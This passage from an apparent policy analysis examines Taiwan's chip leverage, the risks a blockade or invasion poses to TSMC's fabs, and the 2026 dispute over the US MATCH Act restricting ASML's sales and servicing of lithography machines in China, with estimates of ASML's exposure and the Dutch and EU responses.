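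Critics answer that every fab in Arizona reduces what the United States would lose if China took the island. Taiwan also gives up bargaining power it can't easily recover, since a finished fab won't be moved back if Washington breaks a promise. Former president Ma Ying-jeou, of the opposition Kuomintang, accused the government in 2025 of selling TSMC to Trump as a "protection fee". Eric Chu, then the party's chairman, condemned Lutnick's proposal for an even split as plunder. President Lai Ching-te's government denied that Washington had forced TSMC to invest and insisted that the most advanced work would stay in Taiwan.

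According to the Stimson Center, the administration's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States and in the silicon shield. In *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*, CFR expects the trade agreement to bring some stability but not to resolve the two governments' differences over chip manufacturing.

The critics are more convincing about the 2030s than about the next few years. Until the 3 nm and 2 nm fabs in Arizona are running at scale, with packaging plants nearby, the United States will depend on Taiwan about as much as it does now. After that, Washington could threaten TSMC with less fear of hurting American companies. This would strengthen the cooperation argument's premise that defying Washington is worse than complying, but it would leave Taiwan worse off.

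China's dependence on Taiwan's chips already does less to deter an attack, because American rules have cut Huawei and many other Chinese designers off from TSMC's advanced processes. The fewer chips China can buy from Taiwan, the less it would lose by stopping their production. The protection Taiwan gets from American dependence is also uncertain, because needing Taiwan's fabs gives the United States a reason to deter a war but also a reason to avoid fighting one around them.

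### Blockade or invasion

China hasn't ruled out taking Taiwan by force. In December 2025, its military rehearsed a blockade of the island's main ports. A blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them, because Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. The trade agreement would commit Taiwan to buying more American gas and building more storage. Fabs also need a steady supply of foreign materials. The Stimson Center notes that chipmakers faced helium shortages when the war in Iran halted production in Qatar, which supplies 34 percent of the world's helium.

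Some American commentators have suggested destroying TSMC's fabs to keep China from capturing them. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could instead remotely disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The sources said ASML had assured Dutch officials of this after American officials raised concerns. The companies and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. There is no public account of how such a shutdown would work, whether it would be permanent or who could order it.

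The evidence that ASML's machines depend on its servicing is much stronger than the evidence that ASML can disable them remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's fabs inoperable because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. China would therefore probably be unable to keep captured fabs running for long, even if ASML cannot disable the machines remotely. If it can, a government could also use that ability in peacetime to enforce a limit on chip production, although the Dutch government would presumably have a say.

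Disabling the machines would deny them to China but wouldn't replace the lost chips. Suppose the United States lost 90 percent of Nvidia's output, in line with Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips, while Huawei kept producing. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 put Nvidia's output at 23 million H100 equivalents and Huawei's at 880,000:

880,000 / 2.3 million ≈ 38 percent

Even if Huawei made no additional chips, its output would go from less than 4 percent of Nvidia's to more than a third, because Nvidia's output would fall. The estimate is rough, since a war would also disrupt China's suppliers, and the loss of TSMC's packaging could cut Nvidia's output further. The United States could still regulate its own data centres and the chips already in them. But it would have lost the foundry it uses to check who is ordering advanced chips, and a much larger share of new ones would come from fabs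 outside U.S. oversight.

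## The Dutch dispute over the MATCH Act, 2026

The U.S. government offered Taiwan lower tariffs in return for tighter export controls. The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both houses of Congress introduced in April 2026, would instead give the Netherlands and other allies that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to stop their companies from selling and servicing certain machines in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on those companies. The Dutch government joined a U.S.-led alliance on chip supply chains in June, but it has lobbied hard against the bill. On 8 December, a softened version was still under consideration as part of the annual defence bill.

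### What the April bills cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) have the same basic structure. Both start with a list of "covered" equipment, which includes at least:

- every tool that already needs an American licence to go anywhere in China;
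- every immersion DUV lithography machine;
- some specialised etching and deposition tools, including those that make the vertical connections in stacked memory.

Dutch and American rules had classified immersion machines by overlay accuracy, but the House bill covers all immersion machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics".

Officials would also have to look for other tools that China can't make in volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool would count as comparable only if a chipmaker outside China would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's. Since SMEE has sold very few machines for printing chips, officials could add dry DUV machines, which ASML can now sell to China without a Dutch licence.

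The bills combine two kinds of ban. The first would stop sales and servicing of covered equipment anywhere in China, except at existing foreign-owned fabs. The second would stop almost any foreign tool, covered or not, from going to particular Chinese plants. These include fabs that make advanced chips, the plants of Chinese toolmakers, and every plant belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT or YMTC. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes that the law itself would name these five companies as restricted, so officials couldn't simply take them off a list.

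The table shows how this would change ASML's business:

| Machine and buyer | Dutch rule in 2026 | April bills |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for a Chinese-owned fab | Licence, case by case | No sales or servicing |
| Dry DUV for SMIC | No licence | No sales or servicing |
| Dry DUV for an unrelated Chinese maker of older chips | No licence | Allowed unless officials add dry machines to the list |
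| Immersion DUV for TSMC's Nanjing fab | Licence, case by case | Exempt from the new bans |

The House bill would reach machines made in the Netherlands by applying to any product with controlled American content, instead of only those above the usual 25 percent threshold. The Senate version leaves out the word "controlled", so even an ordinary American cable would bring a machine under the bill.

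ASML couldn't avoid the controls by replacing its American parts. Both bills also cover any product containing a chip presumably made with American technology, and every modern lithography machine contains chips. BIS used the same reasoning in its December 2024 rules but exempted the Netherlands and 32 other countries. The MATCH Act would make such an exemption depend on what each ally does.

### The 150 days

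American diplomats would have to start talks with allies as soon as the bill became law. The House bill requires officials to tell Congress after 150 days whether every ally that supplies the equipment has adopted matching controls, and to name any that hasn't. The Commerce and State departments must then issue rules that:

1. bring covered machines and components from that country under American control;
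2. require a licence to service tools in the named Chinese plants, and refuse it;
3. ban exports of other tools to those plants.

Commerce could impose controls by regulating the whole machine or by limiting how foreign companies use essential American components. It could end these controls if the ally later adopted its own. If the ally then weakened its controls, officials would have 60 days to restore the American ones.

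The bills allow only one extension, of up to 90 days, for an ally already taking "concrete, verifiable steps". If the April version became law on 31 December 2026, the Dutch deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension. By comparison, the Dutch government took almost eleven months to match the American rule of October 2023.

The Senate bill is slightly less strict. Before imposing controls on an ally's companies, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would harm national security. The bill also describes a negotiated agreement, with "positive incentives" for allies, as the best route. But it has no end date, while the House version would expire after five years.

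According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the bill would be Congress's first major attempt to write export controls into law, and the result would be almost impossible to change. The House version would be less permanent because it has an expiry date. Even so, an administration could no longer drop these controls in a trade deal, as one did when it suspended the ownership rule that affected Nexperia. Allies would gain some certainty that the United States wouldn't abandon a policy they had made sacrifices to follow, but they could no longer negotiate exceptions with Commerce, as the Dutch did under Biden.

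### From April to the defence bill

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the House bill on 2 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics page *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), which also lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version on 13 April with another Republican and two Democrats, including the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer.

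In July, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two others on AI chips to the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure included in it can become law without a separate vote. The House approved its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

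Support grew in the autumn after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom U.S. officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China has denied the allegation, and Huang told Congress that he hadn't shared sensitive information. The episode made lawmakers more eager to restrict China's access to chips in general, though it did not involve ASML. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

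IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on the morning of 8 December that another senator, the Democrat Ruben Gallego, had said the bill was too broad and could slip to 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time. Later that day, a senior House Republican released a defence bill of more than 4,000 pages that included a softened MATCH Act. The House could vote on the defence bill that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). That makes a delay less likely, though the Senate would still have to agree.

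Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Reuters that the new version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. That ban resembles the April bills' option of restricting American components. His description doesn't cover servicing or the 150-day deadline, so either may have changed.

If the measure is dropped from the defence bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the Congress that meets in January. It could still pass after a delay, because Democrats helped write both versions and Gallego expects support for restricting China's access to chip technology to continue.

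### Why servicing matters

A lithography machine has to place each new pattern within a few nanometres of the last one, millions of times a year. Its laser and moving parts wear out, its measurements drift, and its software needs updates. ASML's engineers often do this maintenance on site, visiting China's immersion machines about every six months.

The April bills define servicing broadly enough to stop nearly all of this help. The definition includes installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely. The bills would also stop ASML from sharing "industry best practices for maintenance".

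A ban on sales alone would take years to limit expansion at the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), they have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. The same article says that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. On that timeline, if servicing stopped in the middle of 2027, yields would start to fall by the end of 2028, while CXMT and YMTC could still be installing stockpiled machines.

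Large AI dies would suffer most. Suppose poor maintenance raised SMIC's defects from 0.3 to 0.4 per cm². The simple yield formula gives:

| | Yield at 0.3 defects | Yield at 0.4 defects | Fall in working dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² phone chip | 74% | 67% | about 10% |
| 400 mm² Huawei AI die | 30% | 20% | about 33% |

The defect rates are illustrative, and misaligned patterns don't ruin dies as randomly as the formula assumes. But the comparison shows why a servicing ban could hurt Huawei's AI chips more than SMIC's other products. SMIC could respond by using its best-maintained machines for Huawei's chips, which would leave worse machines for other customers.

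Chinese fabs would also try to maintain the machines themselves. They could take parts from some machines to repair others, and hire former ASML engineers. Software may be less of an obstacle than the bill's supporters hope. The American Enterprise Institute reports that in December 2024 BIS restricted software that could adapt DUV machines for multiple patterning, but that Chinese engineers have reportedly kept writing their own.

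A servicing ban would also have disadvantages for Western governments. BIS has counted on toolmakers' staff in Chinese fabs, who might notice misuse of the machines, and those staff would leave. The Dutch government could also no longer deter Chinese restrictions on rare earths by threatening to stop maintenance, because maintenance would already have stopped.

### What ASML could lose

Published estimates of ASML's exposure range from about 10 percent of its revenue to a third, partly because they measure different things:

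| What the estimate measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| All business with China in 2025, at 33 percent of revenue | €10.8 billion |
| All business with China in 2026, at 20 percent of forecast revenue | €8.6 billion to €9.0 billion |
| Sales at risk from the bill | Up to $9 billion |
| Full ban on servicing | 14 to 15 percent of revenue |
| Loss of Chinese demand in 2028 | 10 percent of forecast revenue |

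The first figure may be too high. IO+ applies 33 percent to ASML's whole revenue of €32.7 billion, but in other published figures 33 percent is China's share of machine sales alone. ASML earned €24.5 billion from machines and the other €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades. If the percentage applies only to machine sales, China bought about €8.1 billion of machines.

ASML's 2026 forecast for its Chinese business is the better guide to what it has at stake now. The amount is similar to that for 2025, but it is a smaller share of the company's total because ASML has grown quickly. The $9 billion estimate, which IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) attributes to the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, is therefore close to ASML's entire Chinese business.

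The servicing estimate comes from ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, who also expected operating income to fall by 16 to 17 percent. A loss of 14 to 15 percent of 2025 revenue would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion. That is more than half of what ASML earned from servicing and upgrades worldwide, although most of its machines are outside China. Dassen's figure must therefore include more than servicing fees. It probably also includes lost machine sales, because a Chinese fab that can't get a machine serviced has little reason to buy another.

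The number of machines involved is just as uncertain. IO+ writes that more than 300 ASML systems operate in China, but that figure probably refers only to immersion systems, because China's shares of 2024 and 2025 sales alone come to about 280 machines.

The lowest estimate is from JP Morgan, which cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent in early December (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). A loss of €9 billion would be 10 percent only if ASML's revenue reached €90 billion, well above the $71 billion it projects for 2030. JP Morgan must therefore have expected ASML's Chinese business to be smaller by 2028, or thought that ASML would keep or replace part of it.

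ASML could survive any of these losses. Even without China, its 2026 revenue would be higher than its total revenue in 2025. It objects because it would permanently lose a profitable business and might eventually face a Chinese competitor.

### The case for the bill

Baumgartner said that the United States must not leave "open back doors" through which China could acquire chipmaking tools, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The main one is the gap between American and allied controls. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from a hawkish lobbying group, praises the bill for closing that gap. American toolmakers would also have to obey the countrywide ban, so they have a commercial interest in seeing it applied to their Dutch and Japanese competitors.

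The most developed argument is in *The Lithography Loophole*, an April report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute. The report argues that current controls depend too much on who buys a machine and what the buyer promises to make with it. A Chinese company that isn't on a blacklist can order a machine for older chips, then improve it and use it for advanced ones. The report recommends judging machines by what they can do, presuming that no advanced machine should go to China, and ending maintenance of capable machines already there.

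Fedasiuk and Torres present their proposals as a complement to the MATCH Act, but they would exempt immersion machines that couldn't realistically make advanced chips. The April bills would ban all immersion machines. Congress's approach is easier to enforce, because officials wouldn't have to judge each model or worry about later upgrades. But ASML would lose more sales that pose little risk.

According to the report, controls have been "broadly effective" so far, with China producing only 1 to 2 percent as much as the U.S.-led chip industry, but its concerns are mainly about the future. By its estimate, machines already in China can make the 1.6 million dies Huawei wants in 2026, so only the servicing ban, and not a ban on new sales, could affect Huawei's current plans. In the longer run, restricting CXMT might matter more than restricting SMIC, since high-bandwidth memory is Huawei's tightest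 limit.

### Objections and replies

The Dutch government's main objection is that each country should set its own export rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in November, in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, that a foreign ministry spokesperson had made this argument to Politico and called "extraterritorial measures" "unacceptable between partners". Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went further in December, saying that the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect". The government prefers to decide each licence separately.

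Supporters can reply that the Dutch would still have the first chance to act, and that American controls would follow only if they refused. Fedasiuk and Torres also call direct American control a last resort. But the bills fix the result in advance, so a Dutch minister could issue the rules but hardly ever approve a licence. In September 2024, by contrast, the Netherlands recovered the power to approve or refuse each sale of an older immersion machine.

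The Dutch government's record with case-by-case licensing is the weaker part of its position. Dutch officials licensed many of ASML's best immersion machines for China in 2023 and were then surprised by how many the company shipped. A U.S. senator could reasonably conclude that such licences don't reliably keep machines out of advanced fabs.

ASML's Dassen said in October that limits on sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. But China already has a programme to replace ASML's immersion machines, and more sales wouldn't stop it. Suddenly ending servicing might speed up that programme by making Chinese fabs more willing to accept an unproven local machine, but it would also deprive them of the working ASML machines they need in the meantime.

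The European Commission objects to the bill's method. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another. Americans can answer that they have consulted the Dutch about ASML since 2018, and that the bill requires another round of talks. But talks are a poor example of consultation when one side can impose its terms after 150 days. Earlier agreements on immersion machines might have ended even sooner if the Dutch had signed them under a public deadline.

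Some European politicians accuse the United States of asking more of ASML than of Nvidia, which has sold advanced AI chips to China. Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, members of the European Parliament, argue that selective enforcement could damage trust, according to IO+. The December defence bill partly addresses their complaint. McGuire said it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. A permanent or five-year limit on ASML would still last longer than that ban.

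The bill would affect more companies than ASML. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* counts Japan's Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets. The bill could also make memory scarcer, because it names CXMT and YMTC, which make ordinary memory as well as any they supply for AI. If poorly maintained machines reduced the two companies' output, phone and computer makers would have to buy more from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which are already short of capacity because of AI.

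The exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs reduces this risk, because the South Korean companies could keep running their plants in China. But it doesn't protect CXMT's and YMTC's output. Supporters of the bill might accept more expensive memory in order to slow Huawei, but consumers in Europe would also pay more because of a policy their governments didn't choose.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a U.S.-led arrangement to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce reliance on Chinese technology. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia have signed it, and the Netherlands joined in June 2026. Darroch reports that the Dutch government hoped membership would show Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable security partner, making further limits on ASML unnecessary.

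That hope explains how the Dutch could join the alliance and still reject the bill. The government joined partly to argue against the bill. It offered to cooperate on supply chains and wanted to keep control of ASML's exports in return. It also has its own reasons to depend less on China, especially after Nexperia's customers ran short of chips and China threatened to restrict rare earths.

The two positions do conflict if Pax Silica's members are supposed to share the costs of restricting China. A country that wants its partners' help against Chinese pressure while its largest company earns about €9 billion a year in China is asking them to trust it. But a partner that threatens to override a new member's law months after that member joins gives other countries less reason to sign up.

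Membership gave the Dutch little extra time. By 24 June, ministers were in Washington about the bill for the second time in a short period, and Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated after the talks, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten and Sjoerdsma later promised to do everything in their power to stop the bill. DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML* reported that by the end of November, the cabinet was also seeking help in Brussels. Sjoerdsma planned more talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

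### If the bill passes

Washington would have a practical way to enforce the bill without cutting off ASML's supply of light sources. The Commerce Department could let Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, keep shipping them to the Netherlands on condition that ASML didn't put them in machines for China. ASML could then keep supplying TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Stopping all of Cymer's exports would be a much less credible threat, because it would soon delay the chips that Nvidia and other American companies need.

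ASML would very probably obey. It has promised to follow the law wherever it operates, and about 80 percent of its 2026 revenue comes from outside China. A customer that lost its maintenance could then sue ASML under China's 2021 blocking statute. The Chinese government could also restrict rare earths or punish European companies in other industries.

Dutch licensing power wouldn't solve this problem, because an export licence permits a sale but doesn't require one. If the Dutch government licensed a machine for SMIC and the United States banned the sale, ASML would have to choose between making a sale that was legal at home and doing what the U.S. government wanted, a choice it avoided in 2019. This time American law would apply to the sale, so refusing it would be safer.

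The Netherlands could use its power more aggressively by delaying licences for machines going to the United States. Dutch controls on immersion machines apply to all exports outside the EU, so the government wouldn't necessarily need a new law. But ASML would lose sales in a country where it wants to grow, and Intel and TSMC would have to postpone new fabs. Like an American ban on Cymer's exports, the delays would also hurt the country that imposed them.

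One of the European Union's two other tools is its blocking statute, a 1996 law that can forbid European companies to comply with particular foreign laws. The EU would first have to add the MATCH Act to the statute's list of such laws. When it added American sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared losing the American market. ASML would have even stronger reasons to comply with the United States, and the statute might only expose it to penalties from both sides.

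The EU's anti-coercion instrument, adopted in 2023, puts pressure on the foreign government instead of the European company. It lets the EU impose tariffs, limits on public contracts and other restrictions against a country that uses trade to force a policy change. A threat against American technology companies could matter more in Washington than anything the Netherlands could do alone. But enough member states would have to support it, including some with no chip industry and much to lose in a trade war with the United States.

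A Dutch compromise is more likely than any of these. The April bills would accept allied policies with "the same practical effect" as a ban, so the Dutch government could formally keep its case-by-case system but refuse nearly every application. Ministers could still make that change without publishing it, but it would be harder to keep secret than in 2023, because the bills would require American officials to describe each ally's controls to Congress every year.
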